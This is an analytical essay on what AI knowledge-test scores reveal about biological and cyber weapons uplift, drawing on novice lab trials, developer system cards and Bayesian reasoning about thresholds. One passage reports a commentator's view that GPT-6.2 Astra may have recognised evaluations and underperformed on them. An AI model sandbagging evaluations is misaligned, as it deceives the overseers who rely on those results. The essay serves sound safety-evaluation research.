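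The three explanations imply different things about how much better models would help. If hands-on skill is the barrier, models' virology scores could keep rising without any more novices succeeding. If the advice was wrong, more accurate models should help quickly, and scores on an exam covering the same kind of advice should predict by how much. If novices asked poor questions, a better model will help only if it can handle vague requests or asks for the missing details. Exams rarely test that, because specialists write the questions. All three explanations may be partly true, and a different one may matter most at each step of the work.

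### Know-how that written instructions leave out

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new gas laser, the TEA laser. The design was in scientific journals, and the people copying it were trained scientists. *The TEA Set* (1974) reported that no laboratory got the laser to work from written sources alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with someone who had built a working one. Contact with a go-between who had never built one was not enough.

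Some of the missing knowledge could have gone into a paper. For example, one electrical lead had to be short, but people with working lasers didn't always know that its length mattered, so they had no reason to mention it. Once somebody noticed, they could explain it in a sentence. Other knowledge takes practice to acquire, such as when to stop kneading dough. A baker can write "stop when it feels elastic", but a beginner still has to handle a few batches to learn what elastic feels like.

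Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio draw a similar distinction in their October 2026 essay, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They call tacit knowledge "weak" if an expert could write it down but usually doesn't, "somatic" if it is muscle memory or another bodily skill, and "communal" if it is spread across a group. A model can supply weak tacit knowledge if somebody has written it down. It can describe a somatic skill, but the user still has to practise it.

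When designers of written tests refer to tacit knowledge, they mostly mean the weak kind. Li and colleagues say that WMDP covers some tacit knowledge, and give troubleshooting experiments as an example. Ho and Berg point out that multiple-choice tests and trials in which people only write plans generally miss somatic knowledge. A model that outscores virologists on VCT therefore has much of the knowledge that specialists rarely write down, but the score doesn't show that its user could do the physical lab work. Ho and Berg still think sceptics somewhat overstate this objection, because expert virologists don't seem to treat somatic skill as much more important than the other obstacles.

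Histories of biological weapons suggest that missing know-how can delay even trained specialists. In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), Kathleen Vogel examined the first synthesis of a poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, which some commentators had taken as proof that others could easily repeat it. She found that the work relied on laboratory skills that people had to learn through practice. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how the Soviet Union moved production of an existing weapon to a new plant, where written procedures were not enough and experienced staff spent years adapting the process. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientifically trained members but never produced an effective biological weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes this to poor organisation as well as lack of skill, because secrecy kept people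 from sharing what they knew.

These cases are weaker evidence about what a novice could do with a model. Nobody involved could ask questions of a system trained on much of the published literature, and the state programmes were trying to produce weapons in quantity, which is much harder than the tasks in the trial. Their failures and delays also had several causes, so they don't show how much the missing knowledge alone would have helped.

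The trial gives the hands-on explanation some support. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may teach sterile technique, or how to judge the health of cells by eye, better than text does. But the internet group had no models to compare with YouTube, and the other group rated each model separately, so people who used several models may have divided their credit among them. People may also have preferred videos because the models' advice was unreliable, rather than because they needed to see a demonstration.

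### Why written tests work better for people

Employers and licensing bodies use written tests because people who know more about a job usually do it better. In the 1980s, the US armed forces studied whether their entrance exam predicted how well recruits would perform. The National Research Council reviewed the project in *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991). Service members in jobs such as rifleman, mechanic and radio operator carried out job tasks with real equipment while an examiner scored each step. Many also took written tests about the same jobs, which the services hoped could replace the slow and expensive hands-on tests.

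Recruits with higher written scores tended to do better on the hands-on tests, although the correlation was far from perfect. One reason for the correlation is that recruits learn facts and practical skills at the same time. A mechanic who can name the parts of an engine has usually spent time taking engines apart.

Training can therefore link the two scores in the same way as general ability links AI models' scores. If the amount of training correlates at 0.8 with the written score and at 0.7 with the hands-on score, and nothing else links the two, the written and hands-on scores correlate at

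0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

The written test would be a useful predictor in this invented case even if knowing the facts made no difference to the work.

A language model learns facts about tasks without practicing them. It can train on thousands of descriptions of kneading without ever handling dough, so its score on a knowledge test doesn't indicate practical experience. In a laboratory trial, a novice also has to do the physical work using the model's answers.

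Test scores should still have some relationship to practical ability when a model takes the test, because knowing the facts helps people do a job. A mechanic who knows the correct order of steps avoids mistakes, and a model can pass that order on to someone else. The comparison with soldiers can't show how much of the relationship depends on knowledge that a model can pass on and how much depends on practice that improves both test scores and performance. When a model matches an expert's VCT score, the score is therefore weaker evidence of practical ability for the model than for the expert.

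### The case that inexperience is a weak barrier

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND argue that the need for hands-on experience is not a strong barrier to making a biological weapon, and that safety assessments wrongly assume the work requires skills nobody can put into words. They point to people who completed complex technical work without formal training, including the Norwegian extremist who made the explosives for his 2011 attack. They also list what is needed to produce a virus successfully and conclude that three models from 2024 could describe these elements well enough to guide a user.

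Brent and McKelvey's argument shows that people without formal training sometimes succeed, but not how often novices would. Looking only at famous successes leaves out everyone who tried and failed, and making explosives doesn't require keeping cells alive. Brent and McKelvey also judged the models' instructions as text, without having novices follow them in a laboratory. When novices tried related work with newer models in the Active Site trial that summer, very few finished.

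Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, Jia and colleagues argue more narrowly that tacit knowledge is a range of skills, some of which take only days or weeks to learn, and that people mistakenly treat it as one high barrier.

| Skill | Time to learn, according to Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
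| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They accept that a lack of expert judgement is a real obstacle for novices, but argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. As evidence that people can acquire these skills, they note that US institutions awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems. These figures show that many people can learn laboratory work, but not how quickly someone could learn it alone, because students usually have teachers, working protocols and someone to ask when an experiment fails.

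The trial's participants learned alone, and their results fit the easy end of this range well. So few people passed the micropipetting test at first that on the second day the organisers eased the requirement for moving on to other tasks. By the end, about four in five had met the original standard, whether or not they had access to models. More than half of the internet group also succeeded at cell culture, although scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor.

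People had much more trouble with molecular cloning and virus production. The trial's 39 sessions totaled 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, while Jia and colleagues allow weeks to months for learning to carry out a procedure. Active Site attributes the low completion rates partly to the compressed schedule, so some participants might have finished if they had had more time, with or without a model.

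Hong and colleagues had to estimate success rates before the trial to decide how many people to recruit, and those estimates provide a useful test of the hands-on explanation.

| Core task | Expected: internet alone | Expected: with models | Observed: internet alone | Observed: with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
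| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |

The planners expected models to help least with cell culture, which depends heavily on careful handling, and most with molecular cloning, which involves a lot of planning on a computer. The results showed the opposite pattern, although none of the differences is statistically significant in the full group. Still, if the main problem were that text can't teach manual skills, models should have helped more with cloning than with cell culture.

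### What went wrong in the cloning task

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, a team from SecureBio and RAND, published an analysis of the participants' chats and notebooks that explains why cloning went so badly. They concentrated on a step that participants completed entirely on a computer, choosing which of the supplied components to combine and how. Anyone who chose wrongly could not succeed in the laboratory, however skilfully they worked.

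In the trial's original count, 60 of the 77 people with models requested materials, and 56 of those requests included the right components. Only 12 people produced the correct result. By that count, 44 people seemed to have chosen the right components and then failed in the lab, which would be strong evidence that hands-on work was a barrier.

But many people had requested several components, including wrong ones, so someone who requested the right component might still have used a wrong one. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked the notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt.

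| Stage of the cloning task | People who reached it | Lost before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Had access to models | 77 | 17 |
| Requested materials | 60 | 27 |
| Used the right components | 33 | 4 |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | – |

Of the 65 people who failed, 31 had chosen the wrong components or method. Another 17 made the right choices but failed during the laboratory work. The remaining 17 never requested materials. Some of these may have stopped coming, since 13 people in the model group dropped out or missed too many sessions.

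Success at the hands-on step could therefore be as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29), instead of the 21 per cent that the original count implied. With so few people, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 26 to 59 per cent. The hands-on work was still a barrier, since more than half of those who could have succeeded failed, but the recount shows that wrong choices stopped more people than the laboratory work did.

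The overall success rate is the product of three rates:

(60/77) × (29/60) × (12/29) = 12/77.

The three rates are the share of people who requested materials, the share of those who made the right choices, and the share of those who succeeded at the bench. Better advice would mainly raise the share who made the right choices, which was 48 per cent. If all 60 people who requested materials had made the right choices and 41 per cent of them had succeeded at the bench, about 25 would have completed the task. The overall success rate would have doubled from 16 to 32 per cent. The internet group's rate was 18 per cent.

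That estimate is probably too high, because the 29 people who picked the right components despite poor advice were likely more careful or capable than average, and may also have been better at laboratory work. If the other 31 had succeeded only half as often as those 29 once they had the right components, about 18 people would have finished, or 24 per cent. Rodriguez and colleagues say it is impossible to know how many of the people who chose the wrong components would have failed in the laboratory anyway.

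The 41 per cent figure might also understate people's hands-on ability. Some of the 17 who failed at the bench may have followed bad advice there too, or found the right components too late to try again. The notebooks show what people used in their last attempt, but the count doesn't separate clumsy work from bad instructions or lack of time.

Better cloning advice could have raised the share of the model group that completed all three core tasks, the trial's main result, to 18 per cent at most. Only 18 per cent of the group succeeded at virus production, which participants could attempt without finishing cloning first.

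Rodriguez and colleagues did the analysis after the results were known, and they picked a step where they expected models to be particularly useful. Wrong advice may have mattered less in steps that involved more manual work. SecureBio also wrote VCT and has argued publicly that inexperience is a weak barrier, so an independent check of the notebooks would make the result more convincing. But the main finding depends mostly on comparing the components people used with the ones that would have worked, which leaves little room for interpretation.

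The result is puzzling because the trial's organisers had chosen the models partly for their high scores on cloning questions. Lack of hands-on skill can't explain the failure, since this step involves no handwork. The more likely reason is that an exam question supplies all the relevant information, while in the trial the novice had to find it and give it to the model. Rodriguez and colleagues had expected the model to give good advice only if it received enough context.

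### Asking a model and judging its answer

Hong and colleagues warn that evaluators often use questions worded by specialists to predict how useful a model will be to beginners, who may not notice that an answer is wrong or incomplete. Beginners may also ask less specific questions. For example, a specialist might ask which of three flours suits a wet dough that has to rise overnight, while a beginner might just ask which flour to buy.

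The difference between cell culture and cloning fits both this explanation and the one about wrong advice. Participants got step-by-step instructions for cell culture, which a short, general question can produce. For cloning, the models had to analyse the sequences supplied in the trial and recommend components from that supply, and they often got these wrong. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but their requests were correct about as often.

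Wrong answers were hard to spot because they were fluent. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, as saying models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The people who requested several components may have done so because they couldn't tell which suggestion to trust. If so, they had the same problem as the novices in the question-answering study who couldn't decide between two models that disagreed.

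Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less likely to believe that the models helped them, while the internet group, who couldn't use models, became more likely to believe that models would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so harder work alone probably doesn't explain why the model users lost confidence. That drop in confidence doesn't show whether the models gave bad advice or the participants asked bad questions, since either would have caused it.

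Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that people who used the models more did better, as they might have if the models had been very useful. People in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but their total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. Neither heavier use nor uploading more images predicted success at cell culture, the only task with enough successes for the comparison.

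This result is weak evidence that using a model more makes no difference. The estimated odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so heavier users may have done much better or somewhat worse. People also chose how much to use the models, and someone whose cells keep dying has more reason to ask for help than someone whose cells are healthy, which could hide a real benefit. The result also doesn't cover cloning, where the models' mistakes were most obvious.

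Many participants didn't use all of the models' capabilities. Forty per cent of the model group never uploaded an image for analysis, although a photograph of a cell culture shows details that a beginner might not know how to describe. The training before the trial also deliberately left out examples from the laboratory tasks. Training with photographs of real equipment and failed experiments might have helped more.

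The models also didn't clearly make up for differences in participants' reasoning ability. In the internet group, people who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture (odds ratio 1.95). The odds ratio in the model group was almost the same, at 1.84, but was not statistically significant. If the models had replaced most of the participants' own reasoning, test scores should have been less strongly related to success in that group.

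### What better models might change

Rodriguez and colleagues also compared models from mid-2025 with models from 2026, and they report that the newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that had serious consequences in the trial. A mid-2025 model recommended the wrong components and method for the cloning step, while a 2026 model recommends the right ones.

The older models also did much worse when a prompt was poorly written. If novices got poor help because they asked bad questions, a better model could help them more even if their questions stayed the same. Suppose a model gives the right advice 90 per cent of the time when a specialist asks and 40 per cent of the time when a novice does. A newer model with rates of 92 and 80 per cent would score barely higher on an ordinary exam, but it would give the novice the right advice twice as often. Evaluators could measure this gap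 by asking a model every question twice, once in a specialist's words and once in wording taken from beginners' chats.

Better advice on a computer doesn't prove that people would succeed in the laboratory, and nobody has yet published a trial that gave this advice to new participants. People with a 2026 model might make the right choices and then fail at the next step, or they might ignore correct advice. They might also word their questions less carefully if they expect the model to work everything out.

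Li and colleagues give another reason why a hands-on barrier might not last. Laboratory automation and outsourcing can reduce the work people have to do by hand, so knowledge may become more valuable even if no one ever learns to handle a pipette well from text. This depends on who has access to the equipment and services, which a knowledge test score doesn't measure.

The explanations also imply different results for trained users. If novices mainly lack the knowledge to ask good questions and judge the answers, a model should help a biologist more than a beginner, at least on problems the biologist can't already solve. Hong and colleagues mention recent projects in which trained researchers worked faster with AI as possible evidence of this. METR notes that the Active Site trial tested only whether a model could help novices do work they couldn't otherwise do. Similar trials with expert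 teams would be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success in new research is harder to define.

A smaller trial of the cloning task could separate the explanations without experts. Evaluators could randomly assign novices to a mid-2025 model, a 2026 model, or a sheet listing the correct components and method. If even the novices with the sheet rarely succeeded, the laboratory work would be the main barrier. If they did well and the novices with the 2026 model did equally well, wrong advice would explain most of the 2025 failures at this task. If the 2026 model gave specialists the right answer but novices using it still chose wrongly, the remaining problem would be how novices question the model and judge its answers.

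## What can a score support in a decision about a model's danger?

A low score on a knowledge test can support a decision to release a model without extra safeguards, if the score is genuine. A high score only removes one reason for thinking the model safe. It doesn't show that the model is dangerous, so the developer has to get other evidence or decide without it.

Rule-out inference is the argument that a model which fails an easier test cannot do the harder, dangerous task. For example, someone who doesn't know what yeast does is unlikely to be able to talk a beginner through baking a loaf. Passing the easier test is weaker evidence that a model can do the task, because the knowledge is necessary but not sufficient. Many people who know what yeast does have never baked a decent loaf.

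### How far a result should move an estimate

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its new model is dangerous, meaning it could substantially help novices make a weapon. Suppose also that dangerous models pass a question test 95 per cent of the time and harmless ones pass 60 per cent of the time, because many models know the facts but give little practical help. The results for 1,000 such models would be as follows.

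| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous models | 95 | 5 |
| 900 harmless models | 540 | 360 |
| Share that is dangerous | 15.0% | 1.4% |

The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which for a pass gives

P(dangerous | pass) = (0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 0.15.

A pass raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 10 to about 15 per cent, while a failure lowers it to about 1.4 per cent. A failure is more informative because harmless models fail eight times as often as dangerous ones, while dangerous models pass only about 1.6 times as often as harmless ones.

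As models improve, more of the harmless ones pass too. If 99 per cent of dangerous models and 95 per cent of harmless ones pass, a pass raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 10 per cent to only 10.4 per cent. A failure would still lower it to about 2.2 per cent, but fewer than one model in 20 would fail.

Whether such a shift matters depends on what the safeguards cost. If they cost *C* and would prevent an expected loss of *L* from a dangerous model, they are worth having when the probability of danger is above *C*/*L*. If that ratio is 5 per cent, the developer should apply safeguards even without a test, because the probability of danger is already 10 per cent, and only a failure would change that decision. If the ratio is 12 per cent, the developer should not apply them unless the model passes. If it is below 1.4 per cent or above 15 per cent, neither result would change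 the decision.

The starting probability has to come from outside the exam, and it should rise as models become more capable. If the developer had started at 50 per cent, a model that failed the original test would still have an 11 per cent chance of being dangerous, which is higher than the first developer assumed before testing.

### When a failure shouldn't reassure

A failing score can't rule out danger if the test requires knowledge that the task doesn't. A model might give good baking advice without knowing the name of the protein that makes dough stretchy. If dangerous and harmless models both pass such a test 60 per cent of the time, a model that had a 10 per cent probability of being dangerous before the test has the same probability after failing it.

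On the SecEval security knowledge test, Qwen3-32B scored one point higher than GPT-5, but GPT-5 did far better on the practical tests. A cutoff between their scores would have flagged Qwen3-32B and cleared GPT-5, even if the one-point gap was due to chance.

A user may also supply what the model lacks. A trained biologist who needs help with one step can get it from a model that would fail a broad exam, so a model whose failure rules out help to novices may still be able to help experts.

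The inference also fails if the low score understates what the model knows, for example because the model refused questions or the evaluator used weak prompts. If one in five dangerous models failed for such reasons when it would otherwise have passed, a model that failed would have about a 6 per cent chance of being dangerous, instead of 1.4 per cent. The score can also go out of date after release. METR points out that other companies may take months to build tools that make a model more useful.

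GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, shows how hard it can be to recognise a false low score. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the AI commentator thezvi, notes that the model's results fell slightly on the tests for "High" biological capability, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. He thinks the most likely explanation is that the model detected the tests and underperformed, deliberately or not. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had.

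Other results fit that explanation less well. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the model scored about 61 per cent on VCT, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra, but lower than GPT-6 Astra on two other knowledge tests. A model that generally held back would probably not have improved on VCT. GPT-6.2 Astra may have become better at long tasks without becoming better at answering questions. OpenAI's rating stayed at "High" despite the slight fall, which would be a poor reason to lower a rating.

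### The same kind of evidence, two different decisions

In 2025, Anthropic and Amazon both had models with considerable biological knowledge, but there was no proof that these models could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic responded with stronger safeguards, while Amazon concluded that its model was safe to release with its existing safeguards.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it designed for models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use weapons such as pandemic pathogens. The company said that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" for Opus 4, but it didn't claim that the model could provide this help. An earlier model, Claude 3 Opus, hadn't reached even the company's most conservative thresholds for biological risk, so its test results supported ruling out the danger, while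 Opus 4's did not.

Question tests made up less than half of the evidence. Ho and Berg counted ten biological evaluations for Opus 4, compared with four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and found that Anthropic gave the most detail, including concrete thresholds. But Anthropic didn't explain where the thresholds in its weapon-acquisition trial came from, so readers couldn't check why it treated those numbers as the start of danger. Anthropic also said it was unsure how uplift in an evaluation translates to the real world, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model.

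Anthropic has since relied more on trials with people, which supplied most of the evidence in its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. One commentator, thezvi, reviewed an earlier 2026 model in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He agreed with the decision to release that model under ASL-3 but thought Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for Opus 5.

Amazon's threshold for Nova Premier is a written description that doesn't include a test score. Krishna and colleagues say a model crosses it by giving expert-level, interactive instruction that lets a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon, beyond what public tools already allow. They describe the model's WMDP scores, 84 per cent in biology and 66 per cent in chemistry, as typical of leading models, which generally score between 40 and 90 per cent. The scores would be typical even if all of these models were dangerous,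 so the comparison doesn't show that Nova Premier is safe.

The scores mainly guided the expert review by Nemesys Insights. Nova Premier answered 78 of the 120 prompts directly, including 44 that the experts had said it should definitely refuse. The experts concluded that the model routinely showed a capability "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological threats. Nobody tested whether a non-expert could use the answers to complete a task.

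This verdict shows the limits of ruling out danger on the grounds that a model lacks a necessary capability. The experts had found such a capability, so that argument no longer applied. Amazon treated the lack of a sufficient capability as support for release, whereas Anthropic treated its inability to rule out danger as a reason for precaution. The models weren't equally strong, which may justify part of the difference. The rest is a disagreement about the burden of proof, which no exam score can settle.

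Amazon's reasoning on cybersecurity relied more on tasks. Krishna and colleagues took Nova Premier's lack of progress on capture-the-flag problems as evidence that it remained within the safety threshold. That inference is reasonable only if the model's safeguards didn't cause the low score. Amazon's security teams also tried to get the model to produce malware and find unknown flaws. They reported that its safeguards worked, which doesn't show that the model lacked the ability.

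### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI gives question tests a larger formal role in biology than in cybersecurity. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting: open-ended ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench, a biorisk knowledge test and a set of virology questions. It also lists four tests closer to research, such as predicting how a protein will function.

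After OpenAI adjusted for refusals, GPT-Rosalind-6 exceeded the "High" thresholds on three of four evaluations (presumably the four question tests). Infobae reports that the company kept the model's "High" rating for that reason. OpenAI also cautioned that the tests measure specific capabilities and do not fully assess a model's ability to cause biological harm.

Requiring several passes has limited benefit. If a developer used four tests like the invented one, with independent errors, passing at least three would raise the probability of danger from 10 to only about 19 per cent. Real question tests are also likely to share errors, since a model that knows a lot of virology but can't guide a beginner would pass them all.

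OpenAI's numerical thresholds have little connection to whether people succeed at practical tasks with a model's help. The threshold on TroubleshootingBench marks where a model answers better than most of the 12 experts who took the test, but a novice might need a much better adviser than that, or might succeed with a much worse one. No trial has shown that novices begin to succeed when a model reaches 80 per cent on the biorisk knowledge test. These thresholds can reasonably prompt further investigation, but they would be a weak basis for judging a model safe because it scored 79 per cent.

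For GPT-6.2, OpenAI uses separate biology tests to assess "High" and "Critical" capability, and lists others as additional information. Turner quotes two assessments from the system card that go beyond answering questions. In one, by Sequitur Research, the model had to plan and run several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms, and recover from its own mistakes, without further guidance. OpenAI has a threshold for the knowledge exam, but says it doesn't yet have an indicative threshold for concerning uplift on Sequitur's test, which more closely resembles the dangerous task.

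In the other assessment, two experts in pandemic science tried to get new ideas for biological threats from a version of the model without safeguards. They found it weak at combining known concepts into novel scenarios. This is useful evidence about the kind of open-ended prompts an inexperienced attacker might write, but one exercise with two people can't establish what the model would do for a more skilled user.

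The outside finding that led OpenAI to change GPT-6.2 before release concerned the model's refusals, not a knowledge score. SecureBio tested an early version, with its biological filters off, on a task about evading the checks that DNA suppliers use. The model refused only 2.1 per cent of requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused them all. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had blocked the task throughout, so the change restored a second layer of protection.

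In cybersecurity, OpenAI defines danger by the tasks a model can do. A model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from a general goal. OpenAI says it assessed GPT-6 Astra with both automated benchmarks and expert-led work. The decisive results came from the experts' tests, in which the model combined unknown flaws to break out of a hardened browser and, separately, to take full control of a hardened operating system (Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026)).

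GPT-6.2 Astra has the same rating. On an internal test with recently disclosed browser flaws, it succeeded in 53.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. In an evaluation by Irregular, it found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems, but no model solved the 15 hardest challenges or broke into a fully protected target. OpenAI was right not to rule out the rating because of those failures, since the rating requires success against many hardened systems, and a model can achieve that while failing against the best defended ones.

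Biology has no equivalent test of the real danger, so developers there still have to argue from questions and harmless substitutes.

### Google and xAI

Google relied more heavily on question tests in 2025 than Anthropic or OpenAI did, and Ho and Berg judged its evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Pro less comprehensive than those of the other two companies. A developer with few other tests can use a low score to clear a model, but a high score gives it little evidence for deciding whether to act.

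As of June 2025, Ho and Berg knew of nothing xAI had published about whether it had tested its models for biological risk. The company's model card for Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, is an improvement because outsiders can at least compare the model's scores on the common question sets with other models' scores. But a high score on a saturated set such as WMDP or LAB-Bench would hardly change an estimate of danger.

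### Precaution, harder tests or physical trials

People who accept that high scores are ambiguous still disagree about what to do next. Some would apply safeguards anyway, some would build harder tests, and others would run laboratory trials. The invented example can show what each test would add. All of its four rows start from a 10 per cent probability of danger.

| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Danger after a pass | Danger after a failure |
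|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question test | 95% | 60% | 15% | 1.4% |
| Same test, saturated | 99% | 95% | 10.4% | 2.2% |
| Harder test | 60% | 5% | 57% | 4.5% |
| Laboratory trial | 85% | 5% | 65% | 1.7% |

For the trial, a "pass" means a statistically significant benefit to novices. The 85 per cent is roughly the chance that a trial the size of Active Site's would detect a 15-point increase in completed work, and the 5 per cent is the usual false-positive rate. In this row, a model therefore counts as dangerous only if it helps novices that much on the trial's tasks.

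Ho and Berg considered Anthropic largely justified in strengthening its safeguards as a precaution. They don't think the 2025 evaluations gave strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but the tests measured too little to rule it out, and the results made the risk plausible. The argument depends on the size of the possible loss. A 10 or 15 per cent chance of harm would justify a lot of inconvenience if the harm were a pandemic weapon, but not if it were minor.

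Precaution produces many false alarms. In the first row of the table, 540 of the 635 models that pass are harmless, so 85 per cent of the safeguards would be unnecessary. Legitimate users bear much of the burden. OpenAI tightened its cybersecurity limits for GPT-6.2 and acknowledges that this restricts some legitimate research into software flaws. It also says the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. Similar limits in biology will hinder scientists more as models become more useful to them.

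Developers can reduce this drawback by giving vetted users more access. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind-6, which refuses fewer biological questions, to organisations that can show a legitimate mission, a credible use and control over who uses it. These organisations must also have a qualified person review the model's results before they influence experiments. This helps pharmaceutical companies but not researchers without an institution, who can't get the model.

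If a developer adds safeguards as a precaution whenever a model passes the exam, it will add them to nearly every new model once nearly every new model passes. That may be the right policy, but the developer could then adopt it without running the exam.

Ho and Berg also think that reducing the uncertainty may require harder evaluations. In the table, a pass on the harder test raises the probability of danger to 57 per cent, enough to justify costly action that a pass on the easy test couldn't. But failing the harder test is less reassuring than failing the easy one, because 40 per cent of dangerous models fail it too. Replacing the easy test would therefore lose some evidence of safety, so it makes sense to keep both while weaker models still fail the easy one.

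Making a test more like the dangerous task matters more than making its questions harder. SecureBio has updated VCT to make shortcuts less useful, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 per cent on both versions. This gives more confidence that its score didn't come from shortcuts. But the new version is still an exam, and even more obscure virology questions wouldn't show whether a beginner could use the answers.

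Good tasks take a long time to build and can become too easy within months. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted route for an attacker, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

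Zero Energy can therefore no longer separate the strongest models, but any model that passes it has still broken into a realistic network. Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply a true success rate of at least about 74 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. By contrast, a model can pass a saturated exam without being able to carry out an attack.

METR argues for physical trials, reasoning that exams could help rule out danger only while models did worse than experts. The author says trials are perhaps "first among equals" and should be weighed with other evidence. Trials can underestimate the risk if participants are slow to learn how to use the models, and a trial with novices gives little direct evidence about a team of experts designing something new.

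Trials are also too slow for individual releases. According to METR, companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the model's release. The laboratory sessions alone in the Active Site trial took eight weeks.

Its results also went out of date quickly. The analysis of the cloning mistakes appeared 15 months after the sessions ended, when newer models no longer made several of them. Finding that a mid-2025 model gave little help doesn't show that a model released that much later would do the same. A finding that the model did help would have stayed useful for longer, since a newer model would probably help at least as much.

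To deal with the delay, METR proposes preparing safeguards before a trial shows they are necessary. Filters for dangerous biological and chemical requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that waited for proof would have no filters ready when it arrived. Using filters early also gives the company time to reduce the number of harmless questions they block.

This suggests using different evidence for different decisions. If a model matches experts on questions, its developer has enough reason to start building and testing safeguards, because that work is relatively inexpensive and takes months. Restricting everyone's access to a model, or withholding it altogether, has much greater downsides and calls for evidence from tasks or trials. But the developer of an open-weight model has to decide at release whether to restrict or withhold it, with whatever evidence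 it has.
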